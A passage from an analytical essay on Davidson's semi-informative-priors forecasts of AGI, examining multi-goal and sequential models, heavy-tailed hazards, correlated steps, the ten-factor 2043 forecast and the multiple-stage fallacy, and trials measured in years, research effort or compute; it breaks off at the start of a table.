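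Davidson recommends matching the models over a period for which the forecaster is comfortable with the single-goal model's predictions. He considered both 50 and 100 years when he chose his first-trial probability, so either would suit him. The table below shows the chance of AGI by 2036 for three matching periods. In each row, the models with several goals give the same total chance of AGI over the stated period as the single-goal model with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The middle row differs slightly from Davidson's figures because it uses exact matches, while his figures use rounded inputs.

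| Matching point | Total up to that point | One goal | Two goals | 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 14% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| 100 years | 25% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 500 years | 63% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

With a match at 100 years, changing the number of goals moves the forecast from 4.2% to 7.0%. Changing the matching point has a larger effect, moving the forecast from 2.9% to 9.9% with a hundred goals. A forecaster could overlook this choice while debating how many breakthroughs AGI requires.

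Davidson reports that matching the models at 50 years instead of 100 gives the same qualitative result, with the probability held down for a shorter time and a smaller boost afterwards. For the chance of AGI by 2036, however, his formula gives a larger boost with the 50-year match. A two-goal model matched at 100 years gives a 15% chance that AGI would have arrived by 2020, against 18% for the single-goal model. When the match is at 50 years, the two models agree in 2006, and the two-goal model gives 19% by 2020. The earlier match also requires easier goals, so the later hazards are higher. With a hundred goals and a 50-year match, the chance by 2036 is 2.3 times the single-goal figure. This exceeds the factor of two that Davidson generally allows for a change of framework, for which the conjunctive model is his example.

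Matching the models' total probabilities over 500 years can instead produce a very low forecast. Davidson mentions this possibility for a forecaster who starts from a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and assumes a hundred goals. The single-goal model gives AGI a 33% chance in the first 500 years and a 1.5% chance by 2036. The hundred-goal model with the same 500-year total gives only 0.1% by 2036, because it gives AGI only about a 0.5% chance in the whole first century. In effect, this forecaster would have been nearly certain in 1956 that a hundred years of work would not be enough. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident of that, given how long other ambitious technologies took, but reasonable to give it some weight. He allows for it in his final estimate by giving more weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

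He takes a similar view of sequential models with very many steps, writing that it would not have been reasonable in 1956 to claim that AGI needed so many steps that nobody could complete them by 2020. The comparison between the models depends on this judgement about how uncertain people should have been. A forecaster who knew in 1956 that a long sequence of work lay ahead would have no reason to match the models at 100 years.

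### Not knowing how many goals remain

Requiring two goals instead of one does not necessarily leave more work to do, because researchers may have already reached one of them by 2020. In the two-goal example, a forecaster who knows only that the work is incomplete gives a 56% chance that one goal remains and a 44% chance that both do.

If one goal remains, the chance of reaching it by 2036 is 16/179, or 8.9%. If both remain, the chance of reaching both is 0.8%. Weighting these two figures by their probabilities gives 5.4% again:

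0.56 × 8.9% + 0.44 × 0.8% = 5.4%.

Nearly all of the 5.4% comes from the case in which AI research is one success away from AGI. In the single-goal model, research is always one success away. The two models give roughly similar results because this case has more than half the weight in the two-goal model, and because the remaining goal there is easier than the single goal. The chance of success in 2021 is 1/164 for the remaining goal and 1/364 for the single goal.

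Even with a hundred goals, the forecaster expects only two or three to remain after 64 years, given that at least one does. This is because matching the model to 25% in the first century requires easy goals, each of which has about a 98% chance of having been reached after 64 years. Given that at least one goal remains, there is a 29% chance that exactly one does. The hundred-goal model therefore behaves like a model with only a few goals left, even though nobody has observed any of the successes.

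Davidson gives the same explanation for the sequential model. The forecast allows that only one step may remain in 2020, because the forecaster knows nothing about progress except that AGI has not arrived. A forecaster who knew that both steps remained would give the 0.8%, about a seventh of the combined figure, so the models can stop agreeing once the forecaster knows how many steps are left.

This treatment is reasonable for a forecaster who has heard nothing from the field since 1956. Other people know a good deal about which capabilities AI systems have and lack, although they may disagree about which ones AGI requires. These people can get the models to agree only by leaving out that evidence.

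### Not knowing how hard each goal is

In Davidson's models the forecaster also doesn't know the chance per year for any goal. To see how much this matters, suppose the chance is known, so the wait for each goal has an exponential distribution. In the table, each model again gives AGI exactly a 25% chance in the first century. The rows for unknown chances use one virtual success, and the figures for 2036 and 2100 assume no AGI by the end of 2020.

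| Period | Chance per year | One goal | Two goals | 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | Unknown | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| By 2036 | Known | 4.5% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| By 2100 | Unknown | 18% | 23% | 30% |
| By 2100 | Known | 21% | 31% | 81% |
| Within 200 years of 1956 | Unknown | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Within 200 years of 1956 | Known | 44% | 56% | 98% |

For 2036, the models agree within a factor of two whether or not the chances are known. The shared total for the first century and ignorance about how many goals remain are enough to produce this agreement, but they are not enough for dates further ahead. If the chances are known, the forecast for 2100 ranges from 21% to 81% depending on the number of goals, compared with 18% to 30% if they are unknown.

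If each of the hundred goals has a known 4.2% chance of being achieved per year, the average wait for a goal is about 23 years. Some goals take longer than others, but with so many of them the date of the last one is fairly predictable. The model gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2044 and a 90% chance by 2116. If the chances are unknown, a few of the goals could turn out to be extremely hard, and any one of them would delay AGI. The model then gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2016 and a 90% chance by about 3280.

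The same thing happens when the steps come in order. The sum of k exponential waits with the same known rate has an Erlang distribution, named after the Danish engineer who used it to study telephone traffic. Its survival curve is

S(t) = e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!],

where λ is the rate for each step. With two steps and a match at 25% in the first century, AGI has a 57% chance of arriving within 200 years. With ten steps the chance is 94%. The ten-step model gives 6.9% by 2036 but 66% by 2100, so it looks much like the other models for sixteen years and nothing like them by the end of the century.

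This is because independent delays tend to average out. With k known rates, the standard deviation of the total wait is 1/√k of its mean, or 32% for ten steps. More steps therefore make the date more predictable, even though each step is as random as before. With one virtual success, the delays don't average out this way, because the average wait for a single step is infinite.

A forecaster's knowledge probably lies between these two cases. An engineer who has trained many similar AI systems may know how long the next training run will take, but nobody has a record of past breakthroughs in, for example, reliable long-term planning from which to calculate a yearly chance. If most requirements are familiar, a model with many steps gives a much narrower range of dates than a constant-hazard model, but uncertainty about even a few unfamiliar ones can dominate the forecast.

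### Why the hazards converge

The three columns in the table of hazards above are nearly equal after 10,000 years because each goal's survival curve has a heavy tail.

If k independent goals each have survival curve S(t), the chance that at least one is still unfinished at time t is 1 − [1 − S(t)]^k. When S(t) is small, this is close to k × S(t), because two goals are very unlikely to both be unfinished. The longest of the k waits therefore has a tail about k times as heavy as that of a single wait.

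For steps taken in order, the result is less obvious, because several moderately long waits can add up to a very long one. Mathematicians call a waiting time subexponential if an extremely long total almost always comes from a single long wait. *Asymptotics for sums of random variables with local subexponential behaviour* (Asmussen, Foss and Korshunov, 2013) defines the class by the chance that two independent waits together exceed t, divided by the chance that a single one does. This ratio must approach 2 as t grows, and for k waits it approaches k. The class includes the lognormal distribution and the Pareto distribution, which Davidson's curves approach in their tails. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) describes the result as a tail that becomes heavier by a factor of n when n such variables are summed, but keeps the same shape. The textbook treatment of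 such sums and maxima is *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, by Foss, Korshunov and Zachary.

An extremely long wait almost always comes from one extremely hard step. If a project has taken 10,000 years, one step probably took nearly all of that time, so whether researchers worked on the other steps before it or alongside it barely affects the total.

The two-step sequential model shows this directly. With one virtual success, and with b standing for N − 1 and time continuous, its survival curve is

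S₂(t) = 2b/(2b + t) + [2b²/(2b + t)²] × ln(1 + t/b).

For large t, the first term is close to 2b/t and the second is much smaller. The single-step curve, b/(b + t), is close to b/t, so the ratio of the two-step curve to the single-step curve approaches two. In the matched example, where b is about 74, the ratio is 2.2 after 1,000 years and 2.06 after 10,000. With exponential waits, the ratio is 1 + λt, which grows without limit.

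The hazard depends on the chance of arrival in a single year as well as on the survival curve. Asmussen and colleagues show that the factor k also applies to the chance that the total falls in a short fixed interval, such as a year, for all the standard examples of subexponential distributions. If f(t) is the chance that a single wait ends in year t, the hazard for the whole project approaches

[k × f(t)]/[k × S(t)] = f(t)/S(t),

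and the number of steps cancels. For the longest of k waits, the same cancellation follows from the formula in the previous section, since G(t)^k changes about k times as fast as G(t) once G(t) is close to one.

This explains why a project of many steps ends up with the same hazard as one of its own steps, but not why the matched models agree with each other, since their steps have different first-trial probabilities. If waits were exponential, with known chances, those differences would last forever, because each model's hazard would approach the yearly chance for a single step. In the matched models that chance is 0.29% with one step, 0.69% with two and 4.2% with a hundred.

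When the chance of completing each step is unknown, the differences between the models shrink as failures accumulate. With v virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the estimated chance of completing a step after n failures is v/(vN + n). Once n is much larger than vN, this is close to v/n, so the first-trial probability no longer matters. Every matched model with one virtual success therefore approaches a hazard of 1/n, whatever the number of steps. With half a virtual success, they would all approach 1/(2n).

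This second part of the argument requires a tail that falls like a power of time, which some subexponential distributions don't have. For example, some Weibull distributions are subexponential, but if two of them have the same shape and different typical durations, the ratio of their hazards stays constant. Models built from them and matched at 100 years would not, in general, come to agree.

The tail argument also doesn't explain why the models agree about the 2030s, because it applies only several centuries later. In 2020 the single-goal model was nowhere near its tail. The hazards for 2021 are 0.27% with one goal, 0.35% with two and 0.44% with a hundred. They are this close because the models have the same total for the first century and their hazards had crossed not long before. The ratio of the largest hazard to the smallest then grows for some decades before it shrinks, and it is still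 1.2 after 1,000 years.

### Where the models stay apart

Although the hazards converge, the cumulative probabilities still differ, because each depends on all the hazards up to that date and the models with more goals have higher hazards for centuries after the crossing. By 2100 the chance of AGI ranges from 18% to 30% across the models. Every curve eventually approaches 100%, but the chances that AGI still hasn't arrived keep a nearly fixed ratio. After 10,000 years, those chances are 2.9% with one goal, 2.0% with two and 1.4% with a hundred.

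Whether a gap of 12 percentage points by 2100 counts as agreement depends on what the forecast is used for. The gap is smaller than the effect of changing the first-trial probability in the single-goal model from 1/1000 to 1/100, which raises the chance by 2100 from 7% to 33%. But it is larger than the gap of about 3 points by 2036, and it would be larger still without the shared total for the first century.

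Convergence also depends on all the goals being necessary. Davidson suggests, as future work, a model where AGI can arrive by any of several routes. With two independent routes, the chance that AGI has not arrived by a given date is the square of the chance for one route. Suppose each route has one virtual success, and both this model and the single-goal model are set to give a 25% chance of AGI in the first century. The two-route model then gives 4.4% by 2036 and 19% by 2100, almost the same as the single-goal model. Its hazard, however, approaches 2/n instead of 1/n as failures continue, because researchers have two chances of success every year. The forecasts therefore diverge after this century, and after 10,000 years the chance that AGI has not arrived is 0.4%, against 2.9% with a single goal.

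## When the remaining steps are counted

Davidson's models agree about 2036 partly because his forecaster doesn't know how much work is left. Most people who forecast AGI claim to know something about this. They may say that AI systems still can't plan over long periods or learn from a few examples, and that AGI requires both. A claim like this can change a forecast for 2036 much more than the choice between a model with one goal and one with a hundred.

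### One goal left or two

The table below extends the earlier two-goal example from 2036 to 2100. Each goal has a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of reaching a goal by 2100 if it was unfinished in 2020 is 80/243, and the chance of reaching two such goals is the square of that.

| Belief at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal remains | 8.9% | 33% | 2183 |
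| One or both remain | 5.4% | 23% | 2269 |
| Both goals remain | 0.8% | 11% | 2414 |

A forecaster who knows that one goal remains gives AGI by 2036 a probability eleven times as high as a forecaster who knows that two remain. For AGI by 2100, the ratio falls to three because there is more time to reach both goals, but the gap grows from 8 to 22 percentage points.

Few people can be certain how many steps remain. Someone who is 80% sure that both goals remain, and otherwise thinks only one does, should give a 2.4% chance by 2036 (0.2 × 8.9% + 0.8 × 0.8%). That is three times the 0.8% that someone certain that both remain would give, and about three quarters of it comes from the possibility that only one goal is left. A very low forecast therefore requires confidence about the count as well as a long list of steps.

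### Ruling out the next few years

A weaker claim is that nobody can finish the remaining work within a few years. Davidson's combined estimate, which averages versions of his model that count calendar years, research effort and computing power, gives an 8.0% chance of AGI by 2036. If a reader in 2021 judged from the state of AI research that AGI would not arrive by 2025, the estimate would fall to 4.6%.

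These two figures imply a 3.6% chance for the excluded years, since 0.92/0.954 is 0.964. The five excluded years held almost half of the probability for all sixteen. In the central calendar-year model, which spreads its probability more evenly, excluding the same years lowers the chance from 4.2% to 2.9%.

The year 2025 has since ended without AGI, so this condition no longer requires any judgement about AI research. The model's estimate is 4.6% whether someone foresaw in 2021 that those years would bring no AGI or waited to find out.

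### Reaching a low forecast from unsolved goals

In an appendix, Davidson shows how a forecaster could reach much lower figures by claiming that several independent goals remain. He supposes that researchers have worked on each since 1956 without success. He also gives each a first-trial probability of 1/2, as Laplace's rule does, so every goal initially looks easy.

| Unsolved in 2020 | One goal | Two goals | Three goals | Four goals | Five goals |
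|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

The chance of reaching one such goal by 2036 is 16/81, and the chance of reaching all n goals is (16/81)^n. With three unsolved goals, the forecast is already below 1%. The chances for 2120 fall much more slowly as goals are added, because a goal that is still unsolved after 64 years of work may be solved in another hundred.

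The original number of goals doesn't affect these results. If AGI had a thousand requirements and researchers had met 997 of them, the model would still give 0.8%, because it treats those successes as irrelevant to the last three. Davidson presents this as a sign of how aggressive the independence assumption is.

He suggests it may be more plausible to claim that several goals remain but that researchers took them up only recently, say five years ago. He did not model this case. Under Laplace's rule, each goal would have a 73% chance of being met by 2036, and three goals would have a 39% chance of all being met, which is higher than the 20% for a single goal after 64 years of failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chances would be 13% for one goal and 0.2% for all three. When the record of failure is short, a low forecast needs some other reason to think the goals are hard.

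### Correlation between steps

Suppose AGI requires five steps, each with a 60% chance of completion by some date. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.6^5, or 7.8%. At the other extreme, if one common cause settles all of them, such as whether a single training method keeps improving, the steps succeed or fail together and the chance is 60%.

A simple model covers the cases in between. With probability c a common cause decides every step, and otherwise the steps are independent. The chance of completing k steps is then

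c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.6^k,

and c is also the correlation between any two of the steps.

| Steps | Independent | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 42% | 48% | 60% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 21% | 34% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 15% | 30% | 60% |

With ten steps, a correlation of 0.25 makes success about 25 times as likely as it would be if the steps were independent. In this model, adding steps can't push the forecast below 0.6 times the correlation.

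A forecaster can allow for correlation by raising the probability of each step to reflect the success of the earlier ones. With five steps and a correlation of 0.25, the probabilities to multiply are 60%, 70%, 74%, 79% and 84%. They rise because each success makes it more likely that the common cause is favourable. A forecaster who uses 60% for every step is assuming that the steps are independent, perhaps without noticing.

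Correlation can also lower a forecast. If the three goals in the earlier example, which have each resisted 64 years of work, all share one unknown yearly chance of success, then their 192 yearly failures are all evidence about that one number. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. If researchers had also reached seven other goals of the same difficulty, after an average of twenty years each, the chance would be about 4%. So when difficulties are correlated, a forecaster needs to count the finished steps as well as the remaining ones.

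### Ten factors for 2043

The best-known forecast that lists the remaining steps is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, the funder that had published Davidson's report. It forecasts a demanding milestone, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. A system that surpassed people at everything but cost far more would not meet it, and neither would a cheap system with serious gaps in its abilities.

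The forecast multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on success in the rows above it.

| Factor | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
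| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

For comparison, Davidson's central calendar-year model gives a 5.4% chance of AGI from 2023 to the end of 2043, about thirteen times as much. Part of the gap comes from how AGI is defined, since Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks and so doesn't require robots. Removing the robot factor raises the product to 0.7%, so most of the gap remains.

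The case for a low figure is strongest on hardware. A reader who treats both software factors as certain still gets only 1.7%. If that reader also rules out every kind of derailment, the remaining three factors give 4.4%. Software can improve quickly, but robots, chip factories and power plants take years to build, and all of this has to happen by 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also ask what a more optimistic forecaster would have to believe. They argue that a forecast above 10% requires unreasonably high probabilities for the individual steps. To reach 10%, the ten factors would need to average about 79%, and to reach 50% they would need to average 93%. Their own average is 58%. (These are geometric averages, the natural kind for a product.)

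The 0.4% estimate depends heavily on the 2043 deadline, however. A war that halted chip production for six years might move AGI from 2042 to 2048, which would count as a complete failure in the forecast. The factors for robots, chips and running costs would presumably also rise if the deadline were later. A forecaster could therefore accept the 0.4% and still think AGI likely by 2070.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

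Years earlier, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named a general objection to forecasts of this form. He criticised the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and given him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won, and though one outcome can't show that a 2% forecast was unreasonable, Yudkowsky objected to the method.

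He thinks the main problem is that people multiply the chances of the stages as they appear today, when they should estimate each stage's chance assuming that all the earlier ones have succeeded. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes him suggesting that Silver imagined Trump's later contests without revising his opinion of Trump in light of the earlier victories. Someone who writes down 60% for every step makes the same mistake when the steps are correlated.

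Allyn-Feuer and Sanders state that their probabilities are conditional, but a commenter on the forum copy of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* doubted this for the 60% on algorithms. The reasoning for that figure draws on the many ways complicated projects go wrong, so it looks like an estimate of whether transformative AI is feasible at all. Yet the forecast multiplies it by separate chances that the algorithms learn fast enough and that their running costs are low enough. If the 60% already accounts for slow learning, the 40% for learning speed should be removed, which raises the forecast to 1.0%. If it also accounts for running costs, removing that factor too gives 6.2%.

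Forum commenters also asked whether the hardware estimates allow for help from AI itself. One commenter defended the paper by arguing that if training an early AGI takes between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 operations, that AGI can't help build the hardware for its own training. The commenter argued that the estimates can include help only from its predecessors, such as better narrow AI or an expensive human-level system, and that experience with these gave no reason to expect an explosion in the building of factories and power plants. The commenter is right that an AGI can't help build the hardware needed to train it, but the argument doesn't establish how much its predecessors might speed up construction in the 2030s. Even a modest effect would matter when the hardware factors multiply to 4.4%.

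Yudkowsky also objects that such forecasts often leave out alternative routes, so that some of the listed stages are not necessary. This is less of a problem for the ten factors, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe as necessary steps, because most are broad enough to include several routes. "Researchers invent the algorithms", for example, counts any algorithm that works. The factor for chips and power is easier to question. The cheaper an AGI is to run, the fewer new chips and power plants the economy needs to use it widely. Success on the factor for running costs should therefore raise the chance of sufficient production, and might make massive growth in chips and power unnecessary.

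The remaining objection is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If a forecaster hesitates to give any stage more than about 80%, multiplying enough stages together will make any outcome look nearly impossible. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website, illustrates this with Trump's position in late March 2016, when prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That figure implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of being nominated at the convention if he did. Either number could have sounded overconfident on its own.

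*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that slightly underestimating the probability of each of many stages leads to a large underestimate of the probability that all of them succeed. If each of ten stages has a 90% chance, all ten succeed 35% of the time, but a forecaster who puts each at 80% gets 11%. With alternative routes, slight overestimates accumulate instead. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works, but a forecaster who puts each at 10% gets 65%.

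Halving the chance of failure in every row of the 2043 forecast, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the result from 0.4% to 12%. Still, a general habit of avoiding extreme probabilities doesn't show that these ten numbers are wrong. They range from 16% to 95%, and the lowest, for running costs, has the largest effect on the result. A critic who wants a much higher forecast has to argue that running costs will fall faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect, or that the other rows already include the risk of high costs.

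Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so "fallacy" is a fair name only when a forecaster gets the conditions wrong or includes an unnecessary step. The double counting in the software rows is a plausible example. The ten factors make a reasonable case that the chance of reaching this demanding milestone by 2043 is low, but a much weaker case that it is below 1%.

### The factors in late 2026

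Progress in 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on the software factors. METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic has sped up suggests that 60% for algorithms was too low, as does experts' tendency to underestimate recent progress. Naam's argument that AI systems manage only much shorter tasks in real research is a reason not to treat the algorithms as solved. Raising the two software factors to 90% and 80% would triple the forecast, but only to 1.2%.

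The METR finding also weakens the assumption that predecessors of AGI will not greatly raise productivity. However, the finding concerns AI development, and faster research is not enough by itself to get chip factories or power plants built. Better control software would help with robots, but companies would still have to manufacture them.

The running-cost factor is harder to judge. Today's AI systems do some skilled work cheaply and other work unreliably or not at all, much like the cheap but uneven AI that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders exclude from their milestone. The low price of the tasks these systems can already do is weak evidence of what a system that could do nearly all tasks would cost to run, since the missing abilities may need much more computation.

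Regulation remains a real possibility, and the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If the risks of derailment by war, pandemic and depression were spread evenly over the period to 2043, having avoided them since mid-2023 would raise the 2043 forecast by about a tenth, from 0.40% to 0.44%. But a sixth of the time available for building the hardware has also passed.

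## Counting calendar years, research effort or compute

The hazard so far has been a chance per calendar year, so a year in which a few dozen people work on AI counts as much as one in which many thousands do. Davidson also runs his model with two other units, research effort and computing power ("compute"), which makes the forecast depend on how fast the field grows.

He lists the definition of a trial as one of the model's four inputs, but unlike the other three, it can change the model's structure. Replacing years with months makes no difference once the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability, but replacing years with compute changes the ratio of past to future trials and adds a new quantity to the model.

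The ratio enters through a short formula. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N, n failed trials so far and m more trials before some date,

chance of AGI by that date = m/(N − 1 + n + m).

With trials measured in calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/300, this probability is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2% by 2036, as in the central case. Measuring trials in research effort or compute changes n and m.

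### Why a trial is a percentage increase

Davidson uses three definitions of a trial:

- a calendar year
- a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI
- a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop a single AI system

If total research effort grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of 1% increases, so the calendar-year model is a special case of the research model. Faster growth means more trials per year.

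Davidson rejects counting each researcher-year as one trial because his forecaster doesn't know how hard AGI is to within several powers of ten. With that definition and one virtual success, half of the probability would fall within a ninefold range of total effort, which the field would cross in 21 years if effort grew by 11% a year. The hazard would also settle at about 10% a year and stay there, even after a thousand years of failure. If each trial is instead a percentage increase in effort, the middle half of the probability runs from about 40 to 360 years of effort at the same growth rate.

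He also derives the research definition from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how the level already reached affects further work. If it is positive, earlier progress makes researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

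A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) = δR, and so A = k × R^q, with q = 1/(1 − φ),

where R is the total number of researcher-years and k is a constant. A 1% increase in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, q is 2 and the increase is 2.01%.

The derivation requires φ to be below 1. The evidence is that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate. The derivation also requires every 1% increase in A to have the same chance of producing AGI, which doesn't follow from the equation. Davidson defends this assumption by saying that impressive breakthroughs don't seem to him to become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress. This is plausible, but nobody can measure A, so the economics supports only part of the definition. For compute, he replaces L with the rate at which the largest training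 run grows, and the rest of the derivation is the same.

### Converting years into effort

The first-trial probability of 1/300 came from the history of other technologies, measured in years. To convert it for the research model, Davidson assumes that research effort in an ordinary field grows 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, the research model would give the same forecasts as the calendar-year model.

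His preferred estimate for AI is about 11% a year, based on 20 years of growth in peer-reviewed papers. At that rate, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 trials and the next 16 years as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

Growth adds failed trials as well as future ones, which limits its effect. At 21% a year, the highest growth estimate among his sources, the forecast is 11%. The forecast can't exceed 20%, however fast the growth, if the rate is the same before and after 2020, because the period before 2020 then always contains four times as many trials as the 16 years after it. The forecast also depends on the growth rate assumed for a typical research field. If that rate is 8.6% a year, the chance by 2036 is only 5.1%.

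The compute model needs a rate for converting between research and compute, which Davidson bases on an OpenAI study of ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort doubled roughly once over the same period. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of compute.

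He starts the count with one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. By 2020 the largest run was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 operations and cost about $4.6 million. He estimates this as an increase of almost 18 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), 11 from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending. By 2036 he expects computing to become another hundred times cheaper and spending on the largest run to reach either $100 million or $100 billion. These two spending levels imply a further 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude and a 7% or 13% chance of AGI by 2036, respectively.

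### The forecasts for 2036

Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with compute. Increasing the number of required goals from one to a hundred, with the total for the first century fixed, raised the calendar-year forecast only from 4.2% to 6.9%. The choice of what to count therefore affects the forecast more than the number of goals AGI requires, at least for this date.

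The change of unit accounts for only part of the 15%. Counting compute from 1956 at the exchange rate of five gives about 10%. Davidson reaches 15% by averaging this model with three other compute models, two of which ignore all failures before the largest runs reached a certain size.

The exchange rate also makes a large difference. If one doubling of research is worth only one doubling of compute, the forecasts for low and high spending rise to 13% and 22%. If it is worth ten, they fall to 4.4% and 8.1%. At that rate, the compute model with low spending gives nearly the same result as the calendar-year model.

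### Late start dates

The start date made little difference in the calendar-year model, but it matters more when trials are frequent, because a later start then leaves out more failures. In the research model, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the central estimate from 8% to 10% and the high estimate from 15% to 25%. Davidson chose 2000 because that was when a billion dollars could first buy a machine that performs about 10^15 operations a second, a median estimate of the speed needed to match the human brain.

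He applies a similar idea to training. If the first AGI needs at least as much computing power as a brain, and developers must run it for two weeks to find its faults, then AGI is impossible with less than about 10^21 operations. Failures below that level are therefore no evidence that AGI is hard to build. GPT-3's training used only 300 times that many operations.

The table shows the four compute models that make up the 15%. "Lifetime" compute, about 10^24 operations, is the computation in a person's brain up to age 30. "Evolution" compute, about 10^41, is the computation in animal nervous systems over all of evolution.

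| Compute model | Failures count from | By 2036, $100 million run | By 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate with research | 1956 | 7% | 13% |
| 50% chance by lifetime compute | 1956 | 9% | 16% |
| 50% chance by evolution compute | 10^21 operations | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform, 80% chance by evolution compute | 10^21 operations | 15% | 29% |

The evolution model gives a higher forecast than the lifetime model, even though it assumes AGI is likely to need far more compute. In the lifetime model, the failure of AI research so far rules out nearly half of the initial probability. The evolution model discards about 15 orders of magnitude of failed effort and counts only the last 2.5. Measured in orders of magnitude, its forecast for low spending is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%.

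A forecaster needs a reason for discarding so many failures, since discarding them after the fact can justify almost any degree of optimism. The hardware argument is a fairly good reason, because nobody in 1970 could have trained a system with the computing power of a brain, but it fails if AGI can run on much less computing power.

### End-points and the log-uniform model

An end-point is a level by which the forecaster is confident that AGI will have arrived. The model with an unknown constant chance fits such a forecaster poorly because of its heavy tail, just as it poorly fit the 1956 forecaster who was 90% sure of AGI within a century. Davidson's example for compute treats each order of magnitude as one trial. In it, AGI can't arrive before developers use 10^20 operations, and the forecaster is 90% sure it won't take more than 10^40.

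With one virtual success, the chance that AGI needs more than x further orders of magnitude is b/(b + x). If this chance is 10% after 20 orders, b must be about 2.2. The chance of AGI then passes 50% before 10^23 operations and 75% before 10^27. If the forecaster is 95% rather than 90% sure of success by 10^40, even more of the probability falls at the start, and the chance for the first order of magnitude alone rises from 31% to 49%.

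Other curves can meet the same condition without concentrating probability near the start. For example, a log-uniform distribution gives every order of magnitude between the start and the end the same unconditional probability. All three curves below put 10% of their probability beyond 10^40 operations.

| Model | Compute at which AGI becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|
| Unknown constant chance per order of magnitude | about 10^22 |
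| Known constant chance per order of magnitude | about 10^26 |
| Log-uniform | about 10^31 |

The medians differ by a factor of almost a billion. The models have the same start, end and total, so the whole difference comes from their shapes. Matching two models at a distant point evidently does little to make them agree at earlier points.

Davidson recommends the log-uniform model to anyone who thinks AGI is very likely by evolution compute. His version spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^41 and leaves 20% for higher levels. Each order therefore has a 4% unconditional chance, but the hazard rises from 4% for the first order to 17% for the last because the remaining probability shrinks. In the evolution model, the hazard falls from 4.8% to 2.5% over the same range.

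Davidson counts about 2.7 orders of magnitude of compute as ruled out by the largest run up to 2020, which raises the chance for each remaining order to about 4.5%. The chance by 2036 is then 15% if the largest run grows by another 3.3 orders, and close to 29% if it grows by 6.3.

The log-uniform forecasts are higher than the evolution model's because they are based on an 80% chance of AGI by the end-point instead of 50%. The rising hazard lowers them, since it puts less probability on the early orders of magnitude, including those that developers might reach by 2036. If both models use 50%, the log-uniform forecasts for 2036 fall to about 9% and 17%, below the evolution model's 13% and 22%.

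### What happens when growth slows

To convert a forecast in units of effort into a date, one must also forecast effort. Davidson assumes that growth in the number of AI researchers falls from 11% to about 4% after 2036. In his central case, he also assumes that spending on the largest run stays at $1 billion from then on, while the price of computing halves every 2.5 years.

The table applies these assumptions and two alternatives to the model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start in 1956. The compute row uses the exchange rate of five.

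| Trial and growth | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4.2% | 18% |
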